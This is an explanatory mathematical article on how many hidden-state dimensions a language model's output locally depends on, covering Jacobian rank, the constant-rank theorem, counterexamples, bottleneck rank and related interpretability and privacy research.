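# The local rank of a language model's behaviour map: how many hidden-state dimensions its output depends on

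## What does it mean for behaviour to depend on only part of a hidden state?

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a language model computes for one position in a text at one stage of its computation. The model computes its predictions from such vectors, and the local rank is the number of independent directions in which a small change to a vector changes the predictions. If the vector has 4,096 entries and the rank is 50 at every nearby vector, then 50 suitably chosen quantities determine the output in that neighbourhood, and the state can vary in 4,046 other independent directions without changing the output. The part of the state that matters is usually a smaller set of quantities computed from the entries, rather than a subset of the entries themselves.

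The formulation comes from an appendix to *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, a May 2026 preprint by Alexander Okezue Bell of Stanford University. Bell (2026) asked whether an operator who stores hidden states can protect users' prompts by adding Gaussian noise first. None of 1,536 noise settings kept both moderate usefulness and moderate privacy, so Bell proposed storing only the quantities on which the output depends. Bell also proposed a use in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Researchers in that field often describe hidden states by directions of which only a few are active at a time, and Bell suggests sensitivity of the output as a further criterion for choosing them. Bell proves that a local summary exists under certain conditions, using a short argument from a standard result. The number of directions that matter in real models was measured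 on samples of 200 to 2,000 texts. When Bell trained networks to extract such a summary, none of the 44 settings reached the intended balance of usefulness and privacy.

### From hidden state to output

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and gives each token a vector of d numbers. The width d is 768 in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 5,120 in Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The vectors pass through a series of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small, and each layer adds an update to every vector. The update at each position depends only on the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at the last position therefore encodes information about the entire input so far, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out. Here, the hidden state h means this last-position vector after some layer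 ℓ.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary (50,257 rows in GPT-2). This gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities.

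A change to h usually changes these probabilities, and KL divergence is the common measure of how much they change. If p is the old distribution and q the new one, the KL divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical. If a model goes from an even split between two tokens to a 90% to 10% split, the KL divergence is 0.51 nats.

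Bell defines the output precisely with a behaviour map, b_H. To compute it, one replaces the model's hidden state at a chosen layer ℓ with a vector h and runs the remaining layers with the weights frozen. The run continues for H steps under teacher forcing, which means that at each step the model receives the next token of a predetermined continuation, regardless of what it would have generated. If the model generated its own tokens, a tiny change to h could change one of them and make the later outputs jump. Each step yields one logit for each of the |V| tokens in the vocabulary, and b_H(h) is the vector of all H|V| logits. For GPT-2 Small and ten steps, b_H maps 768 numbers to 502,570.

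What counts as "behaviour" depends on the layer, horizon and continuation chosen for the map. The layer determines how much computation remains between the state and the logits. The horizon matters because a state can hold information that only becomes relevant later. If a character's name will come up again at the sixth token of a story's continuation, the part of the state that stores the name might have no effect on the first token's logits but a large effect on the sixth's. Extending the horizon on the same continuation only adds outputs, so it can raise the number of directions that count but never lower it. With a different sequence of forced tokens, the name may never be relevant. Later tokens also draw on the vectors at earlier positions, so b_H is a function of h alone only if those vectors stay as the original prompt left them, a condition that Bell leaves implicit. Because the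 map ends in logits, it counts an equal rise in all of them as a change in behaviour, even though the probabilities stay the same.

### Rank, kernel and sufficiency

Bell assumes that b_H has continuous first derivatives near the states of interest. The Jacobian J at a state h is the matrix of those derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each of the d entries of h. For a single step of GPT-2 Small, J has 50,257 rows and 768 columns. If δ is a small change to the state, the output changes by Jδ, up to an error that shrinks faster than δ. The local rank r is the rank of J, which is the number of linearly independent rows or, equivalently, columns. It cannot exceed d, however many logits the map produces. The kernel is the set of changes δ for which Jδ = 0. These changes have no first-order effect on the output and form a space of d − r dimensions.

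An invented example with three inputs and three outputs contains most of what matters:

b(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (s, s², −s), where s = h₁ + h₂².

All three outputs depend only on s. The first row of the Jacobian is the gradient of s, (1, 2h₂, 0), and the other two rows are 2s and −1 times the first. The first row is never zero, so the rank is 1 at every point. The kernel has two dimensions. It contains (0, 0, 1), because h₃ does not appear in the formula, and (−2h₂, 1, 0), along which the effects of h₁ and h₂ cancel.

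The count stays at 1, but the sensitive direction changes with h₂. It is (1, 0, 0) at h₂ = 0 and (1, 2, 0) at h₂ = 1. Someone who measured the sensitivity at h₂ = 0 and concluded that only h₁ matters would be wrong as soon as h₂ moved away from zero. No fixed direction in the three-dimensional space can replace s, because s is a curved function of the inputs.

A step along a kernel direction is guaranteed to leave the output unchanged only at first order. At the origin, the direction (0, 1, 0) lies in the kernel, yet a step of 0.1 along it raises s from 0 to 0.01, and a step of 1 raises s to 1. Keeping the output exactly the same as h₂ moves away from 0 requires lowering h₁ by h₂², which follows the curve where h₁ + h₂² is constant.

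A representation of the state is sufficient for a behaviour if one can compute the behaviour exactly from it. The full state is always sufficient. In the three-variable example, the pairs (h₁, h₂) and (s, h₃) are also sufficient, but h₁ alone is not, and neither is s², which loses the sign of s. A sufficient representation is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient representation, so it contains no information that another lacks. *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition* (2025) applies this definition to image classifiers, where a derivative of rank C − 1, for C classes, makes the class probabilities locally recoverable from a summary. In the three-variable example, s is minimal because the first output is s itself, so any representation that yields the outputs also yields s. Other minimal representations, such as s³, are relabellings of s and carry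 the same information.

Derivatives give a quick test that every sufficient summary passes, but passing does not prove sufficiency. *Variable-Length Markov Chains on Finite Quivers* (2026), a mathematical paper on random sequences, defines a short window of observations as "first-order locally sufficient" for a longer one if the kernel of the short window's derivative lies inside the kernel of the long window's. The paper does not discuss hidden states, but the same condition can be applied to them. A summary passes if every small change to the hidden state that leaves the summary unchanged to first order also leaves the output unchanged to first order. The pair (h₁, h₂) passes everywhere. h₁ alone passes at h₂ = 0 but fails at h₂ = 1, so passing at one point does not establish sufficiency, even for nearby points. The paper also notes that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates preserve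 rank, which follows from the chain rule. The rank of b_H therefore does not depend on the coordinates used for the hidden state.

For a real language model, nobody can read s off a formula. Instead, the constant-rank theorem guarantees that if the rank equals r throughout a neighbourhood, b_H depends there only on r coordinates u(h). Bell calls u the local predictive quotient.

### Variation, decodability and response

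The "number of dimensions in a hidden state" can also mean the number of directions in which states vary across texts, or the number from which an observer can recover information. Neither is the rank, which counts the directions to which the output responds. Suppose that in the three-variable example every text produces a state with h₁ = h₂ = 0, so that texts differ only in h₃. The states then vary in one direction, an observer can recover h₃ from one direction, and the output responds to one direction. All three counts equal 1, yet every text produces the same output, because the output does not respond to changes in h₃.

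Studies of how hidden states vary usually measure their intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed locally to describe the states that a collection of texts produces. This number tends to be small relative to the width of the hidden state. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated it in six models from the distances between each state and its two nearest neighbours, and found peaks of about 19 to 22 in models 768 to 2,048 wide, or 1 to 3% of the width. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values of 5 to 38 for widths of 768 to 4,096. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) used 50,000 hundred-word sequences from the Wikitext corpus, and found that the intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers and was orders of magnitude below the width, which exceeded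 3,500 in every model.

Along the states that those texts produce, the output can depend on only about twenty quantities, because the directions that both occur in the texts and change the output cannot outnumber those that occur. But the rank of b_H is computed over the whole d-dimensional space, including directions in which no text ever moves the state, so a model whose states lie on a 20-dimensional surface can still have a Jacobian of rank 768. Bell computes one matrix for where the states lie, another for where the loss is sensitive to them, and a third for the directions in which the states of different prompts differ.

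Decodability can also be mistaken for dependence. To find out whether a hidden state contains, say, a word's part of speech, researchers train a probe, which is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts the property from the state. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A probe may not even have found the property it was trained to predict. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical category that relies on the identity of the words, which correlates with their category.

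Several experiments show that the information a probe can recover from a hidden state can differ from the information the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied transformers that process nested brackets. Probes could decode the depth of nesting, distance in the parse tree and the bracket at the top of the stack, which is the next one due to close. Deleting the directions that the probes had found for depth and distance had almost no effect on task performance, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket ruined it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that, in one condition, a linear probe on the last layer could pick out the right answer on trials where the model answered wrongly, with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times the rate of guessing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the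 reverse in vision transformers that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, but replacing those states with ones from another image changed the model's answer.

These experiments show that a probe cannot determine the rank, but a direction they count as "unused" is not necessarily in the Jacobian's kernel. The experimenters deleted whole sets of directions, which is a large intervention, and scored the effect on a task, whereas the Jacobian describes how very small changes affect every logit. In the trials with wrong answers, the probe worked on the last layer, where only a normalisation and one matrix separate the state from the logits. The direction it found may well have raised the logit of the right answer, but too little to make it win. Such a small effect would leave the model's answer unchanged, yet add as much to the exact rank as an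 effect a thousand times stronger.

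## What does the constant-rank theorem guarantee?

Where the rank is constant, the constant-rank theorem establishes from derivatives alone that a local summary like s exists, even if nobody can write it down. Linear algebra contains the simplest case. For a linear map of rank r, one can choose bases for the inputs and outputs so that the map copies the first r coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The constant-rank theorem extends this to curved maps. In the version that the lecture notes *Math 6230* (2020) give, a smooth map (one with derivatives of every order) that has constant rank r takes the form

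(x₁, …, xᵣ, xᵣ₊₁, …) → (x₁, …, xᵣ, 0, …, 0)

near any point, in suitable coordinates on both sides. These coordinates may be curved functions of the original ones, as s is.

Bell's Theorem 18 applies this to the behaviour map. Suppose that b_H has continuous first derivatives on an open set of hidden states, and that J has rank r at every state in the set. Then every state h₀ in the set has a neighbourhood in which

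b_H(h) = g(u(h)),

where u(h) consists of r coordinates and g turns them into the H|V| logits. Another d − r coordinates, v(h), complete the description, so that u and v together identify h, but v does not appear in the formula. Bell takes the normal form from a standard textbook, Lee's *Introduction to Smooth Manifolds* (2012), and drops v.

Theorem 18 assumes only continuous first derivatives, which is not quite enough to conclude that u and g are smooth. For example, the single-variable function b(h) = h + |h|^1.5 has a continuous derivative and rank 1 near h = 0, but no second derivative at 0. If u and g were smooth, their composition b would have derivatives of every order. The correct conclusion is that u and g have continuous first derivatives, which is enough for everything below.

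### The proof, step by step

The usual proof constructs u explicitly. It starts with a lemma, stated in *Math 6230*, that a matrix has rank at least r exactly when some choice of r rows and r columns gives a square block with a nonzero determinant. So if J has rank r at h₀, we can choose r logits and r entries of the hidden state whose r × r block of derivatives, A, is invertible. We then renumber the logits and entries so that these come first.

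Now let u(h) be the r chosen logits and v(h) the d − r entries of h that were left over. The map from h to (u, v) has the Jacobian

[ A B ]
[ 0 I ]

where B contains the derivatives of the chosen logits with respect to the leftover entries, and I is the identity matrix. Its determinant equals that of A, so it is not zero. By the inverse function theorem, a map with an invertible Jacobian at a point has a differentiable inverse nearby, which means that u and v can serve as coordinates near h₀. Up to this point, the proof uses only the rank at h₀ itself.

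In the new coordinates, the first r logits are simply u. Call the remaining logits R(u, v). The Jacobian of all the logits is now

[ I 0 ]
[ ∂R/∂u ∂R/∂v ]

and it still has rank r at every nearby state, because a change of coordinates does not alter the rank. The top rows already supply r independent rows. If ∂R/∂v had a nonzero entry anywhere, the row containing it would be independent of the top rows, and the rank would be at least r + 1. So ∂R/∂v is zero throughout the neighbourhood. This is the step that requires constant rank, since the rank at h₀ alone would make ∂R/∂v zero only at h₀.

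Finally, we choose a box-shaped neighbourhood in the coordinates u and v. A function whose derivatives with respect to v are zero throughout the box does not depend on v there. All the logits are therefore functions of u alone, and g(u) = (u, R(u)).

The construction implies that r of the logits can themselves serve as the local summary, though Bell does not mention this. If the rank of GPT-2 Small's next-token map were 50 throughout some neighbourhood, 50 well-chosen logits would determine the other 50,207 there.

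In the three-variable example, with outputs (s, s², −s) and s = h₁ + h₂², we can choose the first output and the entry h₁, because ∂s/∂h₁ = 1. This gives the new coordinates u = s and v = (h₂, h₃). Inverting the change of coordinates gives h₁ = u − h₂². After substitution, the outputs are (u, u², −u), which don't depend on v.

If we choose the second output instead, u = s² and its derivative is 2s, so the construction works only near states where s is not zero. Near a state with s = 3, s² = 9.61 implies that s = 3.1, because −3.1 lies outside the neighbourhood. Over the whole space, s² is not sufficient because s could be either 3.1 or −3.1. A local summary can therefore be sufficient near each of many states without being sufficient for all of them together.

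A step along a kernel direction normally leaves the output unchanged only to first order. But when the rank is constant, varying v with u held fixed leaves the output exactly the same. In an early draft of *Introduction to Smooth Manifolds*, Lee derives from the rank theorem that the points where such a map takes a given value form a surface with d − r dimensions. In the three-variable example, these surfaces are the curved sheets on which s is constant.

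### Why fewer than r coordinates are not enough

Bell calls u "the smallest object on which behavior can locally depend", but the proof of Theorem 18 shows only that r coordinates suffice. The chain rule gives the matching lower bound. Suppose a differentiable summary c(h) has m coordinates and a differentiable function G computes the logits from it, so b_H(h) = G(c(h)). Then J is the derivative of G multiplied by the derivative of c. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than either factor, and the derivative of c has only m rows, so r ≤ m.

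*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) applies the same argument to a different problem. Some methods of reasoning with language models feed the model a weighted average of several tokens' input vectors, instead of a single token, to keep several possibilities open. But pretrained models often lose the mixture. When Backour blended the input vectors for a red thing, such as blood, a green thing and a blue thing, with weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter, and asked for the colour in one word, the next-token prediction was 99.5% red on average.

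Backour gives a lower bound on how much information about the context a correction needs to preserve such a mixture. Suppose the correction receives m numbers computed from the context and must keep a particular mixture of K components unchanged for every nearby context. The corrected output is then constant, so its derivative with respect to the context is zero. By the chain rule, the context's direct effect on the mixture must cancel its effect through the correction. The effect through the correction has rank at most m because it passes through m numbers, so the direct effect also has rank at most m. The proportions of K components can vary in K − 1 independent directions, because they sum to one. If small changes in context move the mixture in all of these directions, the correction needs at least K − 1 numbers. Backour did not measure whether real models meet this condition, and the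 theorem does not show that K − 1 numbers are enough.

The chain rule applies only to differentiable summaries, but a theorem of topology, invariance of domain, extends the bound to continuous ones. It implies that any continuous map from an open piece of r-dimensional space into a space of fewer dimensions sends some two different points to the same point. In the coordinates u and v from the proof, holding v fixed and varying u gives an r-dimensional family of states. Any two of these states have different outputs, since u consists of r of the logits. A summary from which the outputs can be computed must therefore take a different value at each state in the family. If the summary is continuous, it needs at least r coordinates, however irregular the function that decodes it.

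This lower bound requires rank r only at h₀, because the coordinates u and v depend only on the rank there. Computing the rank at a single state therefore gives a lower bound on the number of coordinates in any continuous summary near that state, but does not show whether that many are enough.

The bound does not apply to discontinuous summaries. Two numbers between 0 and 1 can be packed into one by alternating their decimal digits, so that 0.1234 and 0.5678 become 0.15263748. With a rule for numbers that have two decimal expansions, such as 0.1 and 0.0999…, this loses no information, and the same method can store all 768 entries of a GPT-2 Small state in a single number. But the packing is discontinuous. If the second number is 0, then 0.1000 becomes 0.1 while 0.0999 becomes 0.0090909, so a change of 0.0001 in the input changes the output by about 0.09. The rank therefore limits only continuous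 summaries, which include those computed by a neural network with the usual activation functions. It is not a count of bits, and it does not limit how much information a single coordinate of unlimited precision can carry.

The local summary u is also minimal, for the same reason as s in the three-variable example. Because u consists of outputs, every sufficient representation of the states in the neighbourhood determines it.

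### The coordinates are not unique

The theorem determines u only up to an invertible change of coordinates. Lee's *Introduction to Smooth Manifolds* gives the general result. If two smooth maps have independent coordinates at every point, and each is constant wherever the other is, then exactly one smooth map between their ranges, with a smooth inverse, turns the first into the second. Any two local summaries with r coordinates are related in this way, after shrinking the neighbourhood if necessary. If b_H has only continuous first derivatives, the same holds with continuous first derivatives in place of smoothness.

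Suppose that near some state a model's output depends on two quantities, a and b, where a tracks the tense of the sentence and b tracks whether its subject is singular or plural. The pair (a, b) is a valid u, but so are (a + b, a − b) and (a, b + a³), each of which has at least one coordinate that mixes tense with number. The theorem gives no reason to prefer the first pair. Constructing u from logits also leaves a choice, because many different sets of r logits usually have an invertible block of derivatives.

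The theorem therefore does not identify individual features, the separate, interpretable quantities that researchers look for inside a model. To find coordinates with individual meanings, a researcher has to add another criterion, such as requiring that only a few coordinates be active at a time. The rank can limit how many coordinates such a description needs near a state, but it gives no basis for choosing between two descriptions when each is a function of the other.

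The choice of u does not affect the number r, the surfaces of states that share an output, or the kernel at each state, which consists of the directions along those surfaces. The directions perpendicular to the kernel, however, depend on how the entries of the hidden state are scaled. For the output b = h₁ + h₂, the kernel contains (1, −1), and the direction perpendicular to it is (1, 1). Measuring h₂ in units twice as large leaves the kernel unchanged, but the perpendicular direction becomes (1, 4) in the original units. Which directions the output is most sensitive to therefore depends on how one measures length in the space of hidden states.

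### When the rank is bounded but not constant

After the proof, Bell adds that the rank need not be constant everywhere, and that it is enough if "locally around every typical hidden state the rank is bounded by r". This condition is weaker than the one the theorem requires, because a bounded rank can still change from one state to the next. A counterexample, which is not from Bell's preprint, shows that the weaker condition is not enough to guarantee the theorem's conclusion.

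Let the hidden state have two entries. Define e(t) = exp(−1/t) for positive t and e(t) = 0 otherwise. This function is smooth even at t = 0, where all its derivatives are zero. Now take three outputs:

b₁ = e(h₁) e(h₂)
b₂ = e(−h₁) e(h₂)
b₃ = e(−h₁) e(−h₂)

Each of the three outputs is positive in its own quadrant of the plane and zero everywhere else. The quadrants meet at the origin but do not overlap. At any state, at most one output responds to small changes, so J has at most one nonzero row. The rank is 1 inside the three quadrants and 0 everywhere else, so it is at most 1 on the whole plane.

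If a bound of 1 were enough, some continuous coordinate u would determine all three outputs near the origin, but none does. We can choose a state on the diagonal of each of the three quadrants, as close to the origin as we like. These states have different outputs, so u fails if it has the same value at any two of them. Otherwise, one of the three values lies between the other two. If it belongs to the state in the second quadrant, we can follow a straight line from the first state to the origin and another from there to the third state. Along this path u changes continuously from one outer value to the other, so it equals the middle value at some point. But b₂ is zero at that point and positive at the state in the second quadrant, so one value of u would have to produce two different outputs. The same argument works if the middle value belongs to one of the other states.

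Two coordinates are enough in this case. We can give each quadrant an arrow in a plane, each pointing in a different direction, then multiply each arrow by the corresponding output and add the results. Since at most one output is nonzero, the direction of the sum identifies the output and its length gives the value. The bound on the rank is one less than the number of coordinates needed.

Bell's condition does suffice at many states. As Diffgeom's *Rank of Jacobian is lower semicontinuous* explains, every state has a neighbourhood in which the rank is at least as high as at the state itself. This is because an r × r block that is invertible at one state stays invertible nearby, since its determinant changes continuously. So if the rank equals r at a state and is at most r nearby, it equals r throughout some neighbourhood, and the theorem applies. The theorem can fail to apply only at states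 like the origin in the counterexample, where the rank is lower than at other states arbitrarily close by.

States that have no neighbourhood of constant rank cannot fill an open region. Any open region contains a state where the rank reaches its maximum for that region, and the rank is constant around that state. Every hidden state therefore has others arbitrarily close to it where the theorem applies. For smooth maps in general, however, the exceptional states can still occupy a positive share of the volume.

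### Why constant rank is typical in smooth networks

Most current language models compute real-analytic functions, a subset of the smooth functions for which the exceptional states have zero volume. A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. The function e(t) is smooth but not real-analytic, because its power series at t = 0 is zero but e(t) is positive for every t > 0. A real-analytic function cannot be zero in one region and positive in the next.

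The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic. The activation functions GELU (used in GPT-2) and SiLU (used in Mistral-7B) each multiply their input by a smooth S-shaped function. Softmax divides exponentials by their sum, which is positive. Normalisation divides a vector by a square root, and implementations add a small positive constant under the root to keep it above zero. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, as are quotients whose denominator is never zero. b_H is therefore real-analytic on the whole d-dimensional space when the forced continuation and the earlier positions are held fixed.

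Let r be the highest rank that J reaches anywhere. At some state, an r × r submatrix of J has a nonzero determinant. This determinant is a real-analytic function of h on the whole space and is not zero everywhere, so it can be zero only on a set without volume, such as a curved surface. The rank is r everywhere outside this set, and it stays r nearby because a small change in h cannot lower it and r is already the maximum. Constant rank therefore holds near almost every state, with the same r. The argument does not determine the value of r in an actual transformer or show that the local summaries can be joined into one that works for all states.

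If the three-variable map had only the output s², its rank would be 1 at almost every state and 0 on the surface where s = 0. The output still varies near that surface, so a summary still needs a coordinate there. The rank at an exceptional state can therefore be lower than the number of coordinates a summary needs.

"Almost every" refers to volume in the space of hidden states. A model with a limited context length accepts only finitely many texts, so the hidden states they produce have zero volume, and all of them could lie on the exceptional set. That would take a remarkable coincidence or some systematic effect of training, but the argument from volume alone does not rule it out. A theorem about the weights might rule it out. Bell cites a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, with standard random initial weights, different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, and that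 gradient training never makes two of them coincide. A similar theorem about the rank would cover the states that prompts actually produce, but Bell does not offer one.

The theorem also gives no size for the neighbourhood. If a state lies very close to the exceptional set, the region in which the same coordinates work may be smaller than the distance between the states that any two texts produce. The theorem is useful in practice only if the neighbourhood contains more than one of these states.

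### Networks with sharp switches

Some networks use ReLU, an activation function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so b_H does not meet the theorem's conditions everywhere. But we can divide the space of hidden states into regions according to which ReLU units have positive inputs. If the network contains only ReLU units and linear maps, it computes a matrix product plus a constant within each region. The rank is therefore constant there, and r linear combinations of the entries of h determine the output throughout the region. In a ReLU transformer, softmax and normalisation make the map curved within each region, but it is still real-analytic there, so the argument from determinants applies to each connected region separately.

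The regions can differ in rank. The map (ReLU(h₁), ReLU(h₂)) has rank 2 where both entries are positive, 1 where exactly one is positive, and 0 where both are negative. Each case covers at least a quarter of the plane, so no single rank r holds at almost every state. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, have the same difficulty. OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the ten models that Bell measured, is of this type, and its output can jump at states where the selection of subnetworks changes.

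A ReLU network can also reproduce the three-quadrant counterexample. The smaller of two numbers, min(h₁, h₂), equals h₁ − ReLU(h₁ − h₂), and applying ReLU to the result gives an output that is positive only where h₁ and h₂ are both positive. Two similar outputs are each positive only in one of the other two quadrants. The rank is at most 1 in every region, but no single continuous coordinate is sufficient around the origin.

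A network with GELU units can only approximate this pattern. Each output would still vary slightly in the quadrants where it should be zero, which would typically raise the exact rank to 2 at almost every state. The theorem would then correctly give two coordinates. But a measurement that ignored very weak directions would give a rank of 1, and a summary with one continuous coordinate would make large errors. By the same argument as before, the summary would assign one value to two states whose outputs differ by nearly the full height of a bump, so at one of them the decoded output would be wrong by at least about half that height.

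## Does a local count of dimensions give a global one?

It does not. The constant-rank theorem supplies r coordinates near each hidden state, but a single summary that works for all states at once, such as one encoder for every prompt, may need more than r. A map on the plane is enough to show this. For every point h except the origin, let

b(h) = h/|h|,

where |h| is the length of h. The map keeps the direction of h and discards its length, so every output lies on the circle of radius 1. If |h| = 2, a small sideways step moves the output half as far, and a step directly away from the origin does not move it at all. The Jacobian therefore has rank 1 at every point, and its kernel is the line through h and the origin. The theorem applies everywhere, and near any point the angle of h is a valid local summary.

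The angle is not continuous on the whole domain. It rises from 0° to 360° as h goes once around the origin and returns to its starting point, so it has to jump somewhere. Any other coordinate u that is continuous also fails. Take a point on the circle and subtract the value of u at the opposite point from its value at the first. Moving halfway around the circle swaps the two points and reverses the sign of the difference, so the difference is zero somewhere along the way. The two opposite points there have the same u, but their outputs are a distance of 2 apart, so any decoder that uses only u is wrong by at least 1 for one of them. A single continuous coordinate is therefore not even approximately sufficient.

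Two coordinates are enough, since the output itself has two. One number is also enough if the encoder may jump, for example by reporting the angle from 0° up to but not including 360°. But the encoder then assigns very different numbers to neighbouring states on either side of the jump, which a network with continuous activation functions cannot do. In the three-variable example, s² fails globally but s works everywhere, whereas no single continuous coordinate works for the whole circle.

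Normalisation layers have nearly this form. RMSNorm, a common variant, divides a vector h by the root mean square of its entries, which gives √d × h/|h|, and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. The layer normalisation in GPT-2 first subtracts the mean of the entries. In d dimensions, h/|h| has rank d − 1 and its outputs form a sphere. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem extends the argument about opposite points. Any continuous map from this sphere to d − 1 numbers gives the same value to at least one pair of opposite points, so a continuous global summary needs all d coordinates. Implementations add a small constant under the square root, so the length of h slightly affects the output and the exact rank rises to d. For long vectors, though, a continuous summary with d − 1 coordinates would still make errors about as large as the radius of the sphere.

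### Jacobian rank and bottleneck rank

Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, gave the local and global counts separate names for functions made of finitely many linear pieces, which are the functions that ReLU networks compute. The Jacobian rank of such a function is the highest rank of its Jacobian at any point where the derivative exists. The bottleneck rank is the smallest k for which one function of this kind can compress the input to k numbers and another can compute the output from them.

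The Jacobian rank never exceeds the bottleneck rank, by the same chain-rule argument that gives the lower bound for local summaries. The two ranks are equal if invertible changes of coordinates on the inputs and outputs turn the function into a linear map over the whole domain, but the constant-rank theorem guarantees such coordinates only near each point.

To show that the ranks can differ, Jacot uses a function on the plane that sends every point to the diagonal of its own quadrant and leaves points already on a diagonal where they are. One such function is

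f(x, y) = m × (sign x, sign y), where m is the smaller of |x| and |y|.

The function's Jacobian rank is 1, because each linear piece sends its points to a single line. Its bottleneck rank is 2. A summary with one coordinate would have to map the two crossing diagonals continuously into a line without overlap, which is impossible because four arms meet at the crossing and a point on a line has only two sides. The formula printed in Jacot's appendix uses the larger of |x| and |y| instead of the smaller, which makes the function jump at the axes. The argument requires a continuous function, so the version here uses the smaller.

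As in the three-quadrant counterexample, the obstacle lies at a single point, here the crossing. On the circle, the obstacle comes from the curve as a whole, since no small arc is a problem by itself. *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (Jacot, 2023) also gives the circle as an example, where the identity map has Jacobian rank 1 and bottleneck rank 2.

Jacot introduced the two ranks to describe which functions deep networks tend to learn. Training often includes weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. Jacot took the smallest such sum with which a network of L layers can compute a given function, divided it by L, and proved that the result approaches a value between the Jacobian rank and the bottleneck rank as L grows. The upper bound comes from a construction in which the first few layers compress the input to k numbers, the last few compute the output, and each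 layer in between copies the k numbers, adding k to the sum. Jacot conjectured that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) extends the lower bound to all Lipschitz functions, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input, but leaves the matching upper bound open.

Transformers have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, so a layer can copy any number of dimensions with its weights set to zero. A preference for few dimensions can still come from the matrices that map inputs into the network and outputs out of it, as Boix-Adsera (2025) showed in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*. In linear networks, the penalty on the weights is approximately proportional to the rank when most of it comes from these two matrices, and approaches the sum of the singular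 values when most of it comes from the layers. Boix-Adsera concluded that nonlinear residual networks also favour a low bottleneck rank under some settings. For deep ReLU networks without residual connections, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that the first direction in which training leaves its starting region has bottleneck rank 1, and conjectures that the rank then rises in steps.

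In one of Jacot's experiments, a trained network learned a global summary with the right number of dimensions. The task was to predict how a loss would change during gradient descent from a given starting vector. Apart from a small noise term, this change depends on only two quantities, the squared component of the vector along a fixed axis and its squared distance from that axis. A network with 25 layers of width 200, trained with weight decay, developed two large singular values in the weight matrices of its middle layers and gave nearly the same hidden representation to starting vectors that differed only by a rotation around the axis. None of this work establishes the bottleneck rank of a language model.

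A global count also depends on which states the summary has to cover. Jacot points out that a function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite dataset. It projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then maps each point on the line to its output. One continuous coordinate is therefore always enough for the hidden states from a finite set of prompts. But the function has to be very steep, because its outputs form a single curve that passes through every target. If the targets fill a k-dimensional region, the length of the shortest curve through N of them grows in proportion to N^(1 − 1/k). With a hundred times as many targets, the curve is about ten times as long for k = 2 and about 79 times as long for k = 20. For real prompts, a global count is informative only with a limit on steepness or a requirement that the summary also work between the observed states.

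### Linear summaries across prompts

Other researchers have counted how many numbers a model needs to carry forward from a prompt if its logits must be linear functions of those numbers. In the simplest case, the weights are fixed and only the next token counts as output. The logits for all possible prompts then form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each token. The model computes every row by multiplying a vector of d numbers by the same matrix, so the table's rank is at most d. For GPT-2 Small, the table has 50,257 columns but a rank of at most 768. Yang and colleagues described this limit in 2017, and it became known as the softmax bottleneck.

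A linear count can be larger than both of Jacot's ranks. In the three-variable example, the outputs (s, s², −s) all depend on the single number s, so both of Jacot's ranks are 1. But no single number can be multiplied by constants to give both s and s², so the outputs span a plane and the linear count is 2. Adding s³ and s⁴ as outputs would raise the linear count to 4 and leave Jacot's ranks at 1.

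*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the table beyond the next token. Each row is still a prompt, called a history, but each column is now a continuation, called a future, paired with one candidate for the token after it. The entry is the logit of that token after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary, so raising all logits equally doesn't change the table. Apart from this subtraction, the columns with an empty future form the table of the softmax bottleneck.

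As before, the prompt varies, the weights stay fixed and the summary must be linear. But the outputs now cover many continuations instead of the single one that b_H follows. A new prompt also changes the vectors at all positions, while b_H varies one hidden state and keeps the earlier positions fixed. The two ranks therefore need not agree. The architecture also doesn't limit the rank of the extended table to d, since the columns for each future have rank at most d but those for m futures could together have rank md.

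To measure the rank, Golowich and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from a text dataset, and kept the 50 likeliest tokens after each future. In OLMo-7b, an open model, the singular values of the table fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.536. If 10,000 singular values followed this law exactly, the first 500 would account for about 76% of the sum of their squares. A power law has no point beyond which the remaining directions are negligible, so the table is only approximately low-rank, and its rank depends on how much error one accepts. The error at each rank was nearly the same in sub-tables with 2 to 16 times fewer entries, so it does not seem to be an artefact of the sample size. The low-rank structure was absent at the start of training and appeared early in pretraining.

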